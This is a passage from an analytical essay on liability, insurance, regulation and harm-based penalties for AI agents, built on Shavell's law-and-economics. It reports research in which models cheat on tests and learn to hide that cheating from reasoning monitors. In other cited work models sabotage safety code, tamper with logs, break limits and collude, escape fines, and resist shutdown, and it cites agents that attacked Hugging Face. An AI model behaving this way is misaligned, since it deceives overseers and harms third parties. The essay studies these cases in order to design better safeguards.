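| Full cover for $100 billion | $500 million | $0 |
| Cover for harm above $10 billion | $500 million | $50 million |

Weil's version never does worse than no insurance in this example, but it improves care only if the insurer can check the precaution. In a nuclear example from Shavell's 1986 article, a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance may cut back on inspections and staff training if the insurer won't notice.

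Wealthier firms are less of a problem. As Shavell explains in his survey of accident law, when injurers can pay for the harm and insurers can't observe their care, injurers choose to insure only part of the risk. Full cover would be too expensive, because insurers would expect fully insured customers to be careless. Bearing part of the risk gives injurers a reason to take care, and a law that requires full cover removes it.

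Legislators could instead require every firm to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that this may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care. But an asset requirement also excludes firms that could easily pay for the expected harm. In an example from the 1986 article, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but the expected harm is only $100,000 because accidents are so unlikely. Requiring the plant's owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the $100,000. Similarly, almost all AI developers would be excluded if they had to have $100 billion.

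Compulsory insurance also affects the activity level only if the premium includes the cost of the harm that a firm causes even when it is careful. Under negligence, a careful firm's premium stays low however many projects it undertakes. The developer whose premium rose to $500 million would abandon its project only under strict liability.

### When would insurers reduce the risk from AI?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover reckless firms, or leave customers to pay part of each loss. They can also fund research. American car insurers pay for an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged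 box-ticking, and helped customers hide information.

Trout argues that insurers can contribute most when something other than insurance is already making firms careless. He finds this most likely for rare catastrophes that injure strangers. Customers may refuse to buy a dangerous product, and firms learn to be careful from frequent small losses, but neither protects strangers from a disaster that has never happened. One of his examples, published about seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

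Existing insurance covers few such disasters. Trout finds that ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and have low limits on each claim. He therefore recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes. A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would provide the cover. With no rivals, it would not have to cut prices to keep its customers, and it could fund safety research without other insurers benefiting. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

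A mutual insurer would give each AI developer a reason to care about the others' accidents, as reactor owners do. But AI developers might find inspection harder to accept, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas most electricity companies in 1979 served their own regions. A specialist insurer with its own inspectors might get better access than engineers from a rival developer.

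### How much can an insurer cover?

Trout doubts that commercial insurers could provide more than $20 billion of cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could plainly pay that much themselves, but several smaller developers would probably go bankrupt. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But a company's valuation doesn't show how much cash it has to pay damages, and a catastrophe could destroy much of that value.

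Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason large developers take too little care. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He puts more weight on competition for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that is expensive and benefits competitors. A developer that saves money on safety also puts the whole industry's reputation at risk, not just its own.

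His conclusion about large developers depends on the figure of $20 billion. He chose it because insurers could cover a loss of about that size, and he does not claim that catastrophes will cause no larger losses. In the opening example, suppose the developer adds $20 billion of insurance to its assets of $10 billion, and the insurer can check everything. The precaution then saves the two of them half of one per cent of $30 billion, or $150 million. Insurance therefore improves the incentive, but the precaution costs $200 million, so the developer still doesn't take it.

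Trout has proposed elsewhere that the government insure disasters that no private insurer could cover and charge developers a premium based on their risk. The premium would work much like a tax on expected harm, and the government could spend the money on safety. It could apply even to a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, because developers would pay in advance. But to set the premium, the government would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened.

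### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Trout has also argued for a rule modelled on nuclear law, under which liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes that injure strangers would be strict, limited and exclusive to developers. Strict liability leaves less to argue about in court. He thinks this makes insurers more effective, since some have helped the firms they insure avoid liability by legal manoeuvring. Exclusive liability means the developer pays even if a customer or supplier contributed to the accident. One insurer can then assess the whole risk, but the customer has less reason to be careful.

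More seriously, the limit can remove a rich developer's incentive to take precautions. A limit of $20 billion doesn't change what a developer with $10 billion of assets could lose, because victims could not collect that much from it anyway. But suppose a developer with $300 billion faces the same accident. With no limit and no insurance, the $200 million precaution saves it $500 million, so it takes the precaution. With a limit of $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $100 million, so it skips the precaution, as a judgment-proof company would.

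A higher limit for richer developers would avoid some of this loss, but a company could then put its most dangerous projects in a small subsidiary. Shavell suggests also holding wealthier parties liable if they can control the injurer, as courts sometimes do with a company's owners. For an AI subsidiary, the wealthier party might be its parent company or a major investor.

### Punitive damages for near misses

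To address harms too large to insure, Weil would also let courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. American courts normally require malicious or reckless conduct for punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of harm and leave nobody able to collect damages. The expected harm is $500 million. If the weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident first, a court could add $5 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay $500 million for the risk of the catastrophe, and any payment would be due before the catastrophe happened.

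This works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a small accident were 1 in 100, the punitive damages would have to be $50 billion, and most developers would be judgment-proof again. Insurance might not help, because some American states don't allow it to cover punitive damages.

The developer also has to reduce the risk of the catastrophe, not just the risk of the small accident. Suppose a filter halves the chance of the small accident but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The filter would save the developer $250 million in expected punitive damages, so the developer might install it and ignore a safeguard that worked only against the catastrophe. The developer might also try to conceal a small accident that could cost it $5 billion.

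To avoid these mistakes, a court would have to decide what else could have gone wrong, how likely that was, and which safeguards would have made a difference. In the Hugging Face case, a jury would have to decide whether agents pursuing something other than test answers could have attacked a hospital or a power grid in the same way, and how likely that was. Punitive damages for near misses require a court to estimate a harm that didn't happen, which is at least as hard as answering many of the questions it faces under negligence.

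### Who decides which precautions count?

Insurers can avoid some of these questions when accidents are common. A motor insurer doesn't need to know how often a driver checks the mirrors. It can charge drivers more after they have accidents, so a driver who takes precautions the insurer can't see eventually pays less.

An insurer can learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a developer's accident record. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year, a developer has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. Halving the risk raises that chance to about 95 per cent, so ten years without an accident would hardly help an insurer tell a careful developer from a careless one. The insurer could look at smaller incidents, but it would have to decide which of them were signs of a larger danger.

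So the insurer has to inspect the developer's precautions and decide how much each one is worth, much as a court does when it applies negligence. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide how long the developer should have tested its model, but the insurer must decide this before it can set a premium. A precaution that neither the court nor the insurer can observe benefits the developer only by reducing the losses it still bears itself.

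The insurer has some advantages over the court. It can inspect before an accident, question the staff, and change its terms every year. It also loses money if it requires too little precaution. But it has reason to prevent only the losses it covers, so an insurer that covers $20 billion of a $100 billion disaster may give too little weight to the other $80 billion.

A regulator can order a precaution even if the developer could not pay for an accident. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation by who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to run. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

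AI developers know more than officials about their models, which favours liability for AI catastrophes. But the size of the harm and the possibility that nobody could sue favour regulation. Inspecting millions of drivers would be very expensive, but there are only a few frontier developers, so supervising them would cost little compared with a $100 billion accident.

| | Court | Insurer | Regulator |
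|---|---|---|---|
| When does it act? | After harm, if someone sues | Before cover begins and at each renewal | Before and during the activity |
| How does it learn about precautions? | From evidence at trial | From inspections that it makes a condition of cover | From reports and inspections that the law allows |
| What does it lose if it asks for too little care? | Nothing | Claims, up to the limit of the policy | No money, though it may lose public trust |
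| Which harms can it help prevent? | Those the firm can pay for | Those within the firm's assets and its insurance | Those of any size, if it knows which precautions work |
| Does it limit the amount of activity? | Yes under strict liability, rarely under negligence | Yes, if the premium rises with activity | Only if its rules do |

The regulator has an advantage only if it knows that the $200 million precaution exists and works. If officials require an impressive but useless test, the developer will pay for the test and remain just as dangerous. Trout lists the worry that compulsory insurance might crowd out this kind of regulation, but each can also make the other more effective. Officials could use an insurer's findings to write better rules, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that broke them.

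Even if a regulator requires the right precaution, a developer may do too much of the activity. The developer in the opening example would spend $200 million on the precaution and expect to pay another $50 million in damages, so it would go ahead with a project worth $300 million to it, even though the full cost to society is $700 million. To stop the project, the regulator would have to forbid it or charge the developer for the other $450 million of expected harm. Either would require an estimate of the risk that remains after the precaution.

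## Penalising the AI agent: harm-based sanctions in training

When a court holds an AI developer strictly liable, it makes the developer pay for the harm and leaves the choice of precautions to the company. The court no longer has to define careful conduct, but the developer may still have to, because it is made up of many people and, increasingly, software. Someone in the company has to decide what engineers should check before a release, what instructions the agents receive, and what earns an agent a high score in training.

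Written instructions cannot cover every situation an agent might meet, because foreseeing them all would be impossibly expensive, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. If the developer instead gives the agent a target and trusts it to respect the obvious limits, the agent may break them. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight language models on 828 simulated economic decisions, such as setting wages and sizing trades. The models broke a rule in between 8.5 and 40.6 per cent of the decisions on which they acted.

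In one group of cases, the agent managed investments under a limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. None of the eight models made a trade above the limit when the user asked for one. But two of them exceeded the limit more than 90 per cent of the time when they had only a target for returns and nobody suggested breaking it. A developer that tested only whether the agent obeyed bad requests would have missed these violations.

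### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. Suppose a developer would owe $2 million for an incident, and an engineer can cut the chance of one from 10 to 5 per cent by testing thoroughly. Testing saves the developer $100,000 in expected damages, but the engineer would pay $10,000 to avoid the extra evenings and worry. If the developer can't see whether the engineer tested, it can make part of the engineer's pay depend on whether an incident happens. Testing reduces the engineer's chance of losing that money by five percentage points, so at least $200,000 has to be at stake to make up for the $10,000 burden.

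This arrangement gets the testing done without anyone having to define a good test. But an engineer who tests perfectly still has a 5 per cent chance of losing $200,000. Most people dislike that kind of risk and will take the job only if the developer pays them extra.

Bengt Holmström analysed this trade-off in 1979 in *Moral Hazard and Observability*. Let e be the employee's hidden effort, x the result, s(x) the pay for that result, and u the employee's utility from money. When the employer is risk-neutral, the best contract satisfies

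1/u′(s(x)) = k + m·fₑ(x, e)/f(x, e),

where k and m are positive constants, f is the probability of the result, and fₑ is how much that probability rises with a little more effort. Pay is therefore highest for the results that are the best evidence of effort, which need not be the results worth most to the employer. Even a contract that mentions only results works by drawing conclusions about conduct.

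Holmström also showed that further evidence about effort is useful if it adds information beyond the result itself. Suppose a review of the test records has a 50% chance of catching an engineer who skipped the tests, and never leads to a false accusation against one who did them. A penalty of $20,000 is now enough, and a careful engineer never pays it. A strictly liable developer therefore has good reason to examine conduct, although the court that held it liable did not examine it. To carry out the review, the developer has to decide what counts as having done the tests.

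AI agents seem to remove the main drawback of paying for results. An agent has no salary to lose, and a training process that maximises the average score treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 points the same as a certain loss of 10. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the economics of incentives applies to AI agents at all, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programming tells them to. But in training, the developer does the programming, so it can make harm lower the score.

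### Three ways to finish a task

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the score is the value of the finished task minus the harm that the developer's systems record. The agent can work carefully, work fast and do some harm, or work fast in a way that keeps most of the harm out of the records.

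| Way of finishing the task | Reward | Actual harm | Recorded harm | Score in training | Value after actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | 12 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Fast, with little recorded | 12 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |

If the records were complete, both fast methods would score 7 and the agent would learn to be careful without anyone having to define care for it. The careful method might involve a backup, a slower query or a question to the user, and the agent could discover a precaution that no engineer had thought of. This part of the case for strict liability carries over to training.

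With the incomplete records in the table, the agent learns the third method. The developer may not notice, because its own figures improve. If the agent starts by using each method a third of the time, average recorded harm per task falls from 2 to 1 by the end of training, while average actual harm rises from about 3.3 to 5. Careful behaviour even becomes more common at first, because its score of 10 is above the initial average of 9.3, and it starts to decline only when the average passes 10.

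An agent can conceal evidence without planning to deceive anyone. It might delete temporary files that happen to contain the error log, or work in a system that nobody monitors. But *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) warns that misbehaving agents may also try to alter their own records, and concludes that an agent's own account is not good enough evidence to settle a claim.

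Courts that know they miss some harm can raise the damages, and a developer could similarly multiply the penalty. In the example, any multiplier above 2 makes the careful method score best. But suppose that on another task the fast method does only 1 unit of harm, all of it recorded, while the careful method is again worth 10 and does none. The fast method is now better, because it is worth 11 after subtracting the harm. Its reward and recorded harm are 12 and 1, the same as for the harmful method in the table, so no formula based on those two numbers can encourage one and discourage the other.

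Better measurement can distinguish the harmful method from the one that really does only 1 unit of harm. Suppose the developer fully investigates a random share q of the attempts and finds all the harm in them. The harmful method's average score falls to 11 − 4q, which is below the careful method's 10 when q exceeds 1/4. The method that really does only 1 unit of harm still scores 11. The investigators need to know what counts as harm and where to look for it, but they don't have to say how the agent should have done the task.

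The developer could also forbid the agent from touching the logs. That would be a conduct standard, though much shorter than a list of all the right ways to finish a task.

### Rewarding the answer or the working

Developers can score the steps an agent takes as well as the result. This is the training equivalent of reviewing the engineer's test records. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school mathematics word problems. They trained some models on whether the final answer was right and others on human judgments of each step.

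The two approaches produced similar rates of wrong answers, and scoring only the answers took less human labour. But a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Reducing such cases required either human judgments of the steps or a second model trained to imitate them. Compared with the best earlier system, the researchers' best system cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14 to 3.4 per cent. The rate of wrong answers fell much less, from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent.

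Faulty working behind a correct answer does little damage in a school exercise, but an agent managing a company's database may cause harm through the steps it takes to reach a correct result. Scoring the steps also helps when a task is long. If an agent takes 500 steps and loses points only at the end, the penalty doesn't show which step was the mistake, so training needs many more attempts to find it.

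Developers have nevertheless relied heavily on scoring results. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model it described in January 2025, mainly by checking final answers automatically. The model's success rate on a set of difficult competition problems rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps but gave up, partly because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check. It also worried that models would learn to exploit the scorer. A court judging a blasting firm's training programme faces much the same difficulties.

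Scoring an agent's steps can also teach it to hide them. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote about this openly in its reasoning, so another model could catch it by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, and trained for long enough, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed it. This resembles the third method in the table, except that the penalty fell on evidence of bad conduct instead of on recorded harm.

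### Accidents too rare to learn from

The economic argument for strict liability assumes that injurers foresee the harm they might do. A blasting firm can read about other firms' accidents, hire an expert, or work out the danger from the amount of explosive, so it can learn that it could destroy a house without ever having destroyed one.

Training can penalise an agent only for harm that happens during training. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 units on every task but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does a million units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, so the agent shouldn't take the shortcut. But if the agent takes it 10,000 times in training, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no disaster happens, in which case every score favours the shortcut. The underlying language model may well have been trained on text that describes such shortcuts as dangerous, but the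 agent's training then rewards it for acting as if they were safe.

More attempts would help only if the developer applied the full penalty. A single score of minus one million can disrupt training, so the developer might cap the penalty for any one attempt, say at 1,000. The expected penalty for the shortcut is then a hundredth of a unit, and the agent learns to take the shortcut no matter how many disasters occur in training. The cap has the same effect as a limit on what a firm can pay.

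The developer can simulate disasters or penalise near misses. But the simulation's designers have to imagine what might go wrong, and someone has to judge how close each near miss came to causing harm. The agent can therefore learn much more about dangers the developer has thought of than about others. Leaving the choice of precautions to the injurer was supposed to be most useful for the dangers the developer hasn't thought of.

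In a related objection, Kolt argues that incentives are meant for people who could do the job properly but would rather not, whereas AI agents often do harm because they are not good enough at an unfamiliar task. Training can increase an agent's ability as well as change what it tends to do, so the objection is weaker against penalties in training than against a fine on a finished product. It still applies when the agent meets a situation unlike those in its training, because a penalty cannot teach a skill that the agent had no chance to learn.

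### Training changes what the agent wants

In Shavell's model, a change in the law doesn't alter the injurer's preferences, whereas training changes the AI agent itself. A motorist who has to start paying for accidents still enjoys driving and still likes money, but now finds some trips too expensive.

Several quite different agents could come out of training with the same record. One might avoid harming people, another might avoid actions that the developer's systems record as harm, and a third might do whatever seems likely to earn a high score. They behave alike as long as the records are complete. If the records fail, or if the agent can tell that nobody is scoring it, only the first can be relied on to stay careful. (Words such as "want" are shorthand here for what an agent tends to bring about in new situations.)

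A flawed score can also affect how an agent behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals, which they had not trained it to do. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

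The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks vulnerable to them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. As one remedy, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still learned to cheat and earned the same kind of reward, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. This result is hard to explain if the score is all that matters.

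What the model learned seems to have depended on whether cheating broke a rule. An economist would not expect this, since the incentive to cheat was the same in both cases. A developer that replaces its rules with a penalty for harm may therefore change what else the model learns, as well as its incentive to cause harm.

### When a fine becomes a price

Even if training worked perfectly, strict liability would not produce agents that refuse to do harm. If one way of finishing a task is worth 20 units and causes 5 units of harm, an agent trained with the full penalty of 5 will go ahead. Under Shavell's result, it should, because the gain is larger than the harm. Similarly, a construction firm that cracks a neighbour's window and pays for it is behaving as the theory intends.

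Many people would accept this for cracked windows but not for breaking into computers. The known losses from the attack on Hugging Face were fairly small. If developers had penalised their agents by the amount of such losses, the agents could have learned that a break-in is worthwhile whenever the gain is large enough. A lower score in training also compensates nobody, whereas the construction firm's payment goes to the neighbour.

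Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how language models respond when they read about a fine. They asked each of twelve models, acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a printer toner supplier. A regulation required the supplier to hold an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so compliance cost an extra $2,400.

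When the prompt stated the rule firmly and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier in every trial where they named a supplier, and an eleventh did so in 96 per cent. When the prompt added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent, and Gemma 4 31B's from 100 to 48. With a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 per cent. Five models complied every time with or without the $2,400 fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so some of the smaller drops in other models could be due to chance.

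A company that cared only about money would break the rule whether it faced an unlikely fine of $2,400 or no fine at all, because complying would add a certain cost of $2,400. But the models complied most when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the daycare introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late.

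In the toner experiment, the fine would have fallen on an imaginary company rather than on the models, and the researchers changed only the text that the models read, without training them. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a penalty in training would do. But they suggest that a developer should be careful about telling an agent what its mistakes cost. A strictly liable developer might be tempted to include its expected damages in the instructions, and some agents would then weigh up whether to break a rule that they would otherwise have followed.

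Other parts of the prompt could matter even more than the fine. No model complied more than 9 per cent of the time when the rule was worded as information, the fine was small and the employee mentioned an urgent deadline. News that another company had been fined raised some models' compliance, in Grok 4.1 Fast's case from 8 to 92 per cent.

### Fining agents in simulated markets

A few experiments take money from the agents within a game. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Without any rules, the firms often divided the market, so that each specialised in one good and faced little competition. The researchers ran the game 90 times each with no rules, with a written ban on collusion, and with a system of warnings, fines and suspensions.

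| Regime | Runs with severe collusion, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| No rules | 45 |
| Written ban | 40 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5 |

The enforcement program used public production figures, such as how far each firm specialised, rather than reading the models' reasoning or looking for an agreement, so firms could work out for themselves how to compete. The lowest fine took 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and the highest took all of it. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a sanction based on outcomes can change agents' behaviour when a written rule has failed.

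There are two reasons for caution. The firms under enforcement also received a notice each round explaining what the program was monitoring and how to recover their good standing, so the fines may not explain the whole effect. And the researchers measured collusion by specialisation and market concentration, which the enforcement program also used to decide whom to fine. Firms that kept prices high in a way these measures missed would have counted as a success. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

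Their fines also follow a different principle from strict liability. They reason that a sanction S will deter collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra amount a firm earns per round by colluding and p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the chance is one half, the sanction must be at least $200. The sanction is based on the firm's gain rather than the harm to customers, which makes sense for something that is never supposed to happen. A strictly liable firm would pay for the customers' losses and could keep colluding if its gain exceeded them. To use the stronger sanction, someone has to decide that collusion is forbidden and what it looks like in the data.

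*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. Some agents therefore break rules despite large fines, but the figures don't show how many more violations there would have been without the fines.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When players can punish one another, last-round contributions rise by about twelve tokens among humans, but they fell slightly among language models. The punishment a model received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next, which suggests that the models weren't retaliating.

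By contrast, *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated citizens committed fewer crimes as the punishments described to them became more severe. But a model playing a citizen may only be predicting what a person would do, rather than being deterred itself. The public-goods game also suggests that these predictions don't always match human behaviour.

Agents may also avoid enforcement if they have the choice. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Models trained for reasoning systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it, whereas GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. A developer that fines its agents has to make sure they can't move their work to a setting where the fines don't apply.

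### Should the agent itself be liable?

Some writers want the law to impose sanctions on agents directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a model from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. Similarly, an AI agent could be required to hold registered capital or insurance before trading. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could post cryptocurrency as security, with larger deposits for those with a bad reputation. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent might instead deposit computing time, which it would lose if it broke a contract or failed to keep its safety rating.

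Losing a deposit deters an AI agent only if its training or instructions make it act to keep the deposit. Giving agents property so that they have something to lose therefore does not solve the developer's original problem. The developer still has to decide how the agent should weigh the deposit against everything else.

Kolt thinks that making agents care about their own money could backfire. An agent that looks after its own savings has a conflict of interest whenever it handles someone else's money. If its developer also made it value its freedom, so that the threat of confinement would deter it, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways of stopping it from doing harm.

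A sanctioned agent may also be able to copy itself and restart under a new name, as the owners of a failed company sometimes do to escape its debts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* recommends permanent identities, records of which agent created which, and deposits tied to each identity. A copy would then need a new deposit before it could trade. Registrars would have to enforce these rules and decide when a modified agent counts as a new one.

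The limit on liability is a more basic problem. If victims can claim only against the agent's deposit, even a wealthy developer has as little reason to prevent large harms as a judgment-proof firm. Agent liability would then weaken the incentive of the only party that both responds to financial penalties and can change the agent.

*The Agent Economy* objects that people who are fully liable for their agents will control them tightly and so limit what the agents can do. But strict liability gives an owner reason to allow an agent more freedom whenever the extra work is worth more than the extra harm. It is meant to make owners keep tight control of dangerous agents.

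The better argument for holding AI agents liable applies to agents whose owners cannot be sued. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous accounts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares these agents to ships, which maritime law treats as defendants because their owners may be far away and hard to reach. A court can seize a ship even though the ship cannot respond to the threat of seizure. Similarly, a deposit can pay an agent's victims, and cutting off its access to computing power can stop it, even if the threat of these measures does not change how the agent behaves beforehand.

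If an agent has an owner or a developer, a deposit can be useful without making the agent liable. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that the company providing an agent keep a reserve, and that a program automatically pay the victim from it once someone has verified the misbehaviour. The company then bears the loss and has a reason to train the agent better. But the program pays only for verified misbehaviour, so somebody has to define misbehaviour in advance.

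In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the record of the interaction to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would ask whether the user had ever approved that kind of commitment or the agent had chosen it without checking with him.

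That question is about conduct, and a court would need reliable logs to answer it. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers to build agents that check the limits of their authority, disclose their uncertainty, and keep records for later investigation. A developer that met the standard would have less reason to prevent the harm that remained. But it would at least know what to reward in training, which it could not learn from a bill for 24,000 francs.
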